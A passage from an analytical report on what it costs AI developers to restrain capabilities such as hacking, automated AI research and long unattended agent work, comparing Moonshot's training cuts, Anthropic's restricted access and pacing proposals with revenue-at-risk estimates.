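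At least two things could explain how much ability remained. General coding practice may teach most of what the test requires, as the crashing program suggests. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, which had probably learned from security material in its original training. A developer that filtered its data from the beginning might remove more of the ability, but it would have to test how that affected coding.

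The released model codes very well. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that the released model led open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3. Moonshot appears not to have published coding scores for the uncut version, so the cuts may have lowered the model's score by a few points or not at all. If they lowered its Terminal-Bench score by even one point, the uncut version would have beaten Opus 5.5.

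### How far the two abilities can come apart

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is the best evidence that a model can be strong at coding without being equally strong at hacking. It scored 88.3% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, level with Fable 5 at 88.0%, according to Moonshot AI. But K3 was far behind the frontier models when the UK's AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability, The Decoder reports. A US government evaluation published by NIST also placed it behind, though NIST notes a wide margin of error because the estimate for K3 rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

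K3 may be weak at hacking because of how it was trained. Michael Kratsios, the US science advisor, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best outputs, and The Decoder finds that the hacking results lend this some support. Fable passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn far more about coding than hacking. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's safeguards also limited what a competitor could copy.

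The gap narrowed from K3 to K3.1 Pro, as the hacking score more than doubled while the score for long coding jobs rose by about five points. Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, but the two abilities evidently don't improve at the same rate. A developer may be able to sell a strong coding model that is poor at hacking for one generation, then find that further training has closed much of the gap, even after removing the obvious hacking material from the training data.

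### Restricting access compared with removing ability

| | Anthropic's restricted access | Moonshot's training cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability left in the model | All of it, behind safeguards | Most of it |
| Who can use that ability | Approved organizations | Anyone |
| How attackers could get more | Defeat the safeguards or steal the model | Retrain the downloaded model on security material |
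| Which customers lose most | Unapproved security workers, and companies that object to monitoring | Anyone who wants the model for security work |
| Can the developer tighten the limit later? | Yes | Only in new releases and its own hosted service |

Restricted access protects the public much better than Moonshot's approach while the safeguards hold, and defenders keep a tool that can find thousands of serious flaws. But someone has to approve customers, investigate suspicious use and deal with harmless requests that the classifiers catch. Moonshot's customers face no approval process or monitoring when they run the model themselves.

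According to AsiaOne, Moonshot aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit rises whenever closed models improve. Moonshot is also comparing an unrestricted model with models that may refuse to hack. Criminals can download K3.1 Pro and use all of its hacking ability, but they can't get all of Fable's by paying for access.

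By Moonshot's own figures, though, DeepSeek's open model was already slightly better at hacking, so K3.1 Pro probably added little to the hacking ability anyone could download. This weakens the case for one developer limiting that ability alone. If Moonshot had cut its model's hacking score to 10%, attackers and customers with legitimate security work could both have used DeepSeek's model instead.

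The same problem threatens Anthropic's arrangement. In June, the company warned that competitors might release similar models without safeguards within six to twelve months, according to LeoDex. By August, the Chinese developer Z.ai had built GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as close to American models. Z.ai planned to publish the weights after a two-week delay to strengthen its safeguards. Each such release reduces how much Fable's safeguards protect, while Anthropic's cost of keeping them stays the same or grows as customers find alternatives.

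### Why the effect on revenue is unknown

Anthropic has not published Fable's revenue, and too much changed at once to work out from the company's total revenue what the safeguards cost. Fable was a better model than Mythos Preview at less than half the price. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in August that some customers were also moving from Anthropic's most powerful model to cheaper alternatives. Comparing revenue before and after the retention rule ended would have the same problem, because Anthropic announced the rule's end alongside Fable 5.1 and lower costs for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

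Anthropic sells the same model at the same price with safeguards as Fable and without them as Mythos. Comparing what the two groups of customers spend wouldn't reliably show how safeguards affect revenue, because Anthropic chooses Mythos customers who do security work, and any extra spending could be due to that work. The 5 to 7% of revenue that Anthropic earned from customers who broke its rules doesn't measure the effect either, since it includes commercial breaches.

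Moonshot's case offers even less financial evidence. Moonshot did not sell the version of K3.1 Pro from before it reduced the model's hacking ability, so nobody can compare the two versions' sales. Popularity is a poor guide to revenue because companies can run downloaded weights without paying Moonshot for each token. K3's license let companies use the model internally without a separate agreement but required some businesses that sold access to it to negotiate one, according to TechInformed. Reducing the hacking ability may also have helped Moonshot commercially. A week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, so a model known for hacking could have become harder to sell abroad.

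Anthropic could get closer to an answer from its own records. After Fable 5's launch, it revised the biology safeguards in a way that "substantially reduces false positives", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If the model and price stayed the same, the company could compare what biology customers spent in the weeks before and after the revision, using customers in unaffected fields to allow for general growth. The same comparison after a similar change to the cybersecurity safeguards would show how much revenue false positives cost there, though it would miss customers who had already left and did not hear about the change.

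## How much revenue each kind of restraint would put at risk

How much revenue a developer would lose by limiting a capability depends on who pays for it and how easily those customers could switch to another provider. The table compares the main products. Some of the revenue figures are estimates.

| Product | Who pays | Capability used | Size and growth of revenue | Ease of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
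| Claude Code | Programmers and their employers | Coding, often in long agent jobs | Run rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026, five times September's; perhaps $14.5 billion to $22.6 billion by the end of October | Easy for individuals, harder for companies that have built it into their testing |
| Claude through the API | Software companies and other large businesses | Coding, office agents, simple chatbots | Part of about $13.2 billion of metered revenue in the third quarter, twice the average for the two quarters before | Easy, since many customers also use a rival |
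| Cursor | Programmers | Coding, with a choice of models | Run rate of $2.7 billion in mid-2026, up about a third since February | Very easy, since users can change models inside the product |
| Claude Cowork | Businesses and individuals | Multi-step office work | Not published | Little evidence yet |
| OpenAI's business products | Businesses | Coding, office agents, cybersecurity | About $4.9 billion in the third quarter, double the second | Fairly easy |
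| ChatGPT for consumers | Individuals and advertisers | Mostly advice, search and writing | About $5.1 billion in the third quarter, up 20% | Very easy, since most plans are monthly |
| Claude Mythos | Approved organizations | Hacking and biology, as well as coding | Not published | Harder, while few comparable models come without safeguards |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Users of Moonshot's service and some resellers | Coding | Not published | Very easy |

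The fastest-growing revenue comes from businesses that use agents, and contracts do little to keep these customers from leaving or spending less. Lorica notes that many of Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a long-term agreement to end. Consumers can leave just as quickly, but most would not notice a limit on agents.

### What safety advocates ask for

The most sweeping proposal is to build AI that does not act at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. It would explain what it observes and answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A programmer could ask it why a checkout page fails and get a list of likely causes, but would have to find the file, change the code and run the tests themselves.

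A developer that sold only a question-answering Scientist AI would lose the revenue from agents' repeated calls. At Opus 5.5's list prices, twenty separate questions of the size used in the chat example cost 28 cents, compared with $1.50 for the 40-call agent job. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's next action would do harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. A developer that used it this way could keep much of its agent revenue, since customers would still be buying agents.

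Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to fewer systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* ranks systems by how much control people give up, from those where a model's output has no effect on what the program does next to those that write and run new code without human constraints. They oppose building systems at this highest level because the risks to people grow as people give up control, and they see more promise in agents that leave some control with a person. How much revenue their advice would put at risk depends on how often that person has to step in. Approving a finished repair takes a programmer a few minutes, but approving each of 40 calls would remove most of the reason to use an agent.

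Newer proposals focus on AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in late July 2026 asking the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means choosing how fast AI advances instead of stopping it. Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows how pacing would work in practice, which lets opponents attack proposals that supporters never made.

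Two methods are now fairly concrete:

- **A waiting period.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that stops a developer from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. He sets this out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), along with requirements for risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company.
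- **A cap on research computing.** Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's computing that goes to making models more capable. An auditor would check the company's records, so that rivals could trust them. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

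A waiting period on using a new model for AI research can apply only inside the company or to its customers as well. The post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo, separates the two, which affect revenue differently. An internal limit lets the developer sell the model at once, but customers could then use it for AI research while the developer could not. Extending the limit to customers would close this gap but require the developer to refuse some of their requests.

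### Low and high estimates for four restraints

Revenue at risk equals R × s × l, where R is the developer's revenue in a period, s is the share of that revenue that comes from uses of the capability, and l is the fraction of that share the developer loses after customers have adjusted. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. If half of it came from uses of some capability, and Anthropic lost half of that share, the loss would be 17 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about $4.25 billion a quarter.

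The next table applies the formula to Anthropic. The restraints are:

- **Hacking:** Anthropic sells advanced hacking ability to nobody, including approved defenders.
- **Automated AI research:** in the low case, Anthropic limits only its own use of new models for research. In the high case, it also refuses such work from customers.
- **Long unattended work:** agents stop after an hour and wait for a person's approval.
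- **Coding as a whole:** Anthropic stops improving its models' coding for a year.

Every value of s and l is an assumption.

| Restraint | Low s | Low l | Low loss per quarter | High s | High l | High loss per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1% | 25% | $0.04 billion | 5% | 80% | $0.68 billion |
| Automated AI research | 0% | 0% | $0 | 10% | 50% | $0.85 billion |
| Long unattended work | 10% | 15% | $0.26 billion | 40% | 60% | $4.08 billion |
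| Coding as a whole | 40% | 20% | $1.36 billion | 70% | 80% | $9.52 billion |

The 5% for hacking is loosely based on Fable's safeguards, which at first triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share of sessions may differ from the share of revenue, and some of those sessions concerned biology, so hacking's share of revenue could be well below 5%. It could also be higher if security firms spend unusually heavily. The low l assumes that most defenders would keep using Claude to review and repair code. The high l assumes that they would move to a model that could also test whether an attack works.

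The 10% figure for AI research is close to a guess. It allows for ordinary businesses that train small models, because a refusal rule would affect some of them.

The range for long unattended work is wide because nobody outside Anthropic knows how long its customers' jobs run. A share of 40% would mean that about half of all metered revenue came from jobs of more than an hour. The low l assumes that customers would divide their jobs or have someone approve each further hour, which takes little effort during the working day. Both are harder to do overnight, so a high l is plausible if most of the work runs then.

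For coding, s is an estimated 40% to 70% of revenue. The l values reflect how fast rivals might improve if Anthropic held its models' coding ability fixed for a year. Even the low estimate of revenue at risk for coding is twice the high estimate for hacking.

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some revenue twice. They also leave out what Anthropic would save on the share of revenue it pays cloud partners and on short-term computing.

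The formula can understate the loss when a customer leaves altogether. Suppose a bank spends $1 million a quarter on Claude, $300,000 of it on overnight agents. If the bank moves everything to OpenAI because of a limit on those agents, Anthropic loses $1 million a quarter, more than three times what the bank spent on the agents.

A limit on Anthropic's own research would not reduce revenue at first, but it could delay later models. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, an average increase of about $0.4 billion a week. If all of that growth depended on newer models, and rivals slowed down equally, a two-week delay would lower quarterly revenue by about $0.8 billion and a six-week delay by about $2.5 billion. These estimates are high for a delay that rivals share, because some growth comes from customers finding more uses for existing models.

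### Acting alone and acting together

If only one developer adopts a limit, its customers can switch to a rival, and they have more reason to do so each time a rival releases a better model. If all developers adopt the same limit, customers can only accept it or give up the work.

The table shows how a limit on long unattended work would affect revenue over a year. It assumes that 30% of Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue, or $5.1 billion, comes from this work, and that customers would give up a tenth of the work whether or not other developers adopted the limit. If Anthropic acted alone, some of the remaining work would move to rivals, starting with 5% in the first quarter, then 15%, 25% and 35% of whatever is left. The table also assumes that revenue would stay constant without the limit.

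| Quarter after the limit begins | l if all act | Loss if all act | l if Anthropic acts alone | Loss if Anthropic acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $0.5 billion | 15% | $0.7 billion |
| Second | 10% | $0.5 billion | 27% | $1.4 billion |
| Third | 10% | $0.5 billion | 45% | $2.3 billion |
| Fourth | 10% | $0.5 billion | 65% | $3.3 billion |

Acting alone costs $7.7 billion over the year, compared with $2.0 billion for acting together. The difference is small at first, so a developer could try a limit for a few months and drop it if customers began to leave, though some of them might not come back.

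If American developers agreed to hold back together, the revenue at risk would probably fall between the figures in the two columns, because customers could still switch to Chinese models. Cursor's use of Kimi shows that a determined buyer can change suppliers within months. But Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker models to copy and fewer new methods to steal.

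On November 30, Anthropic began a small experiment in acting alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it to improve future models. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The 14-day wait is well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) suggests that pressure from investors explains the gap.

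*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists the other steps. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from capabilities work to safety and security, on top of the dozens it had already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to reverse them if they prove expensive.

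The release pause is the step most likely to reduce revenue soon, because customers cannot buy a model that Anthropic is holding back. But Fable 5.2 had been on sale for only three weeks, so customers would still have a fairly new model during a short pause. The 14-day wait does not directly affect customers.

Investors did not seem to think the announced steps would seriously harm the business. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, at $98.85, after falling below their $83 offer price the week before. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports the rise, along with growing criticism of the company from people who work on AI safety. One day's trading is weak evidence about the cost, since the shares had been volatile and investors may have expected a longer delay.

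### The third quarter of 2026 as a test

No frontier developer has ever held back its models' coding ability for a year. But when Anthropic's models became less competitive in the third quarter, its growth slowed sharply while OpenAI's recovered.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the second quarter | 144% | 18% |
| Growth in the third quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Revenue added in the second quarter | $6.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
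| Revenue added in the third quarter | $5.4 billion | $3.3 billion |

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue increase fell from 87% to 62%. If its share had stayed at 87%, Anthropic would have earned about $2.2 billion more in the third quarter, equal to 13% of its actual revenue. This is a rough estimate of how much business moved if Anthropic's weaker position caused the whole shift.

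Several other causes probably account for part of that sum. Subtracting the roughly $600 million that Nolan reports Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts leaves about $1.6 billion, or 9% of revenue. This adjustment is generous to Anthropic, because lower prices presumably also brought in some extra use.

Summer holidays may have hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI, because Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses. But holidays cannot explain much of the shift within the business market, since OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the same months. About a quarter of the increase in OpenAI's total revenue came from consumers, few of whom were likely to be choosing between ChatGPT and Claude.

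Anthropic's heavy use of short-term rentals suggests that a shortage of computing power may also have held it back. If customers left because they had reached a usage limit, the quality of the models did not cause the loss. Complaints about Fable's data retention rule also suggest that some customers may have left for reasons other than quality.

A shift of 9% to 13% of revenue is therefore probably a high estimate of what slightly weaker models cost Anthropic in one quarter. By that estimate, if half of its revenue depended on having the best coding and agent models, l was about 18% to 26%. This range is close to the 27% assumed for the second quarter of a limit adopted alone, and far below the 80% in the high case for coding. We can't use the third quarter to test the high case, because Anthropic was never a year behind.

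OpenAI's advantage was also brief. Its run rate stayed at about $50 billion in October and November. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. But Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October implies growth of about 7% a month since the middle of the third quarter, half the rate of about 14% a month between the second and third quarters. Both companies may have been running short of customers who could expand their use so quickly.

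### How Google can pay for frontier work

Google could afford a costly restraint more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI could. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.6 billion and operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, brought in $96.3 billion, while the cloud business had revenue of $30.7 billion and operating income of $11.1 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

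Excluding its cloud business, Alphabet still had operating income of about $29.5 billion. OpenAI's total adjusted costs for the same quarter were about $20.9 billion. In principle, Alphabet's other businesses therefore earned enough to fund a company with OpenAI's costs and no sales.

The illustrative loss of $4.25 billion a quarter would be about a tenth of Alphabet's operating income. For Anthropic, it would be one-fourth of revenue and more than the roughly $2.5 billion of adjusted operating profit it made in the third quarter. Alphabet also has more revenue relative to its commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports commitments of $1.08 trillion extending past 2031, a little over two years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Nolan puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion in early November, or about thirteen years of its revenue.

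Operating income overstates the cash Google has to spare because it spreads the cost of new data centers over many years. Gerut reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other investment in the quarter, leaving free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet expects this spending to reach $300 billion in 2027, and it raised $84.8 billion from shareholders in June. Its shares fell more than 11% after the results, even though cloud revenue doubled.

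Google's search revenue is also less secure than it looks. Its growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and some investors fear that AI is replacing search. If Google held back its general models, it could lose search users as well as paying Gemini customers. One percent of search revenue is about $0.6 billion a quarter, close to the high estimate of what a hacking limit would cost Anthropic.

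Google's cloud income also depends partly on its dealings with Anthropic, so a limit that reduced demand for Claude would also reduce that income. But if Google stayed out of an agreement, it could use its advertising income to keep training better models for years, while the developers that had joined lost customers to it.

### Why restraint could be ruinous

A developer that falls behind may not be able to catch up, because its computing bills are fixed, its customers can leave at any time, and losing revenue leaves it less to spend on research. In the high case for coding, Anthropic would keep about $7.5 billion of quarterly revenue, less than the $9.9 billion it spent on computing in the third quarter. The customers it lost would be using a rival's models, perhaps with weaker safeguards, so the world would be no safer.

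This is largely why Anthropic wants limits to cover the industry. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. He left limits on the pace of progress to a second step, which requires coordination between companies. He wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need the government's support. A coordinated slowdown, he wrote, would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

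The short gaps between competitors support this position. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei considers even six weeks "very substantial". According to Parekh, the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom more than a year. A year without progress in coding could therefore move Anthropic from first place to behind models that anyone can download.

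The argument is much weaker against short or narrow limits. It depends on a large s, a high l and enough time for rivals to pull ahead, and of the four restraints only a long halt to coding clearly has all three. Anthropic could also survive a bad period. Its cash, available credit and the proceeds of its share sale come to about $238 billion, enough to replace $9.5 billion a quarter for six years if its costs stayed the same. Its costs will rise as its computing commitments grow, but the money would still give it time to change course.

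Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when it called for everyone to slow down, and argues that regulation should change companies' incentives instead of leaving them to set the pace. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

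Rivals have spoken in favor of pacing, but their statements don't bind them. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to the September essay, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also called for guardrails. A developer that waits for an agreement may wait a long time, and the need for one gives it a respectable reason to do little in the meantime.

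### Why narrow restraint could be cheap

Few customers pay for hacking or frontier AI research. Restraining both would put $1.5 billion a quarter at risk in the high cases, or 9% of Anthropic's revenue, and almost nothing in the low cases. OpenAI's two-week training pause, which Kahn (2026) reported in August, did not visibly hurt its sales.

A cap on research computing might raise revenue for a while. In an example by Larsen and Dean, research on capabilities falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A developer with more demand than capacity could sell some of that extra computing immediately. Anthropic could also use the extra capacity to replace expensive short-term rentals. Avoiding half of the $5.0 billion it spent on them in the third quarter would have saved $2.5 billion, more than the high estimates for hacking and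 AI research combined.

But the capacity would lose value as the models running on it aged, because customers move quickly to new ones. A developer acting alone might fill its extra capacity for two or three quarters, then lose customers to a rival's newer model.

Limits that put little revenue at risk may also achieve little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from dangerous ones. The waits would then add up to only 84 days.

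Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is less dismissive. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, models how long each measure would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table shows the group's median estimates beside the most that each measure would cost Anthropic in quarterly revenue, using the earlier figure of $0.4 billion for each week that new models arrive late. These costs apply if rivals slow down equally and each wait delays only one generation of models.

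| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Highest cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new model does research | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | $0.8 billion |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | $3.6 billion to $5.3 billion |

In the model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. The training delay could cost Anthropic up to $2.5 billion a quarter, three times as much as the 14-day wait, yet it appears to postpone those capabilities by much less. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run waits, but they cannot use a new AI model in their work until they are allowed access to it.

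The estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that a developer keeps to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. If they are even roughly right, a developer that wants to slow AI research at the lowest cost should limit what its own researchers may use before it delays its products. A 60-to-90-day wait would be expensive for one company acting alone, because its rivals could use their new models for research two or three months sooner after each release. If every developer had to wait, customers would have no faster-moving rival to switch to, and most of the cost would be growth delayed by a few months.
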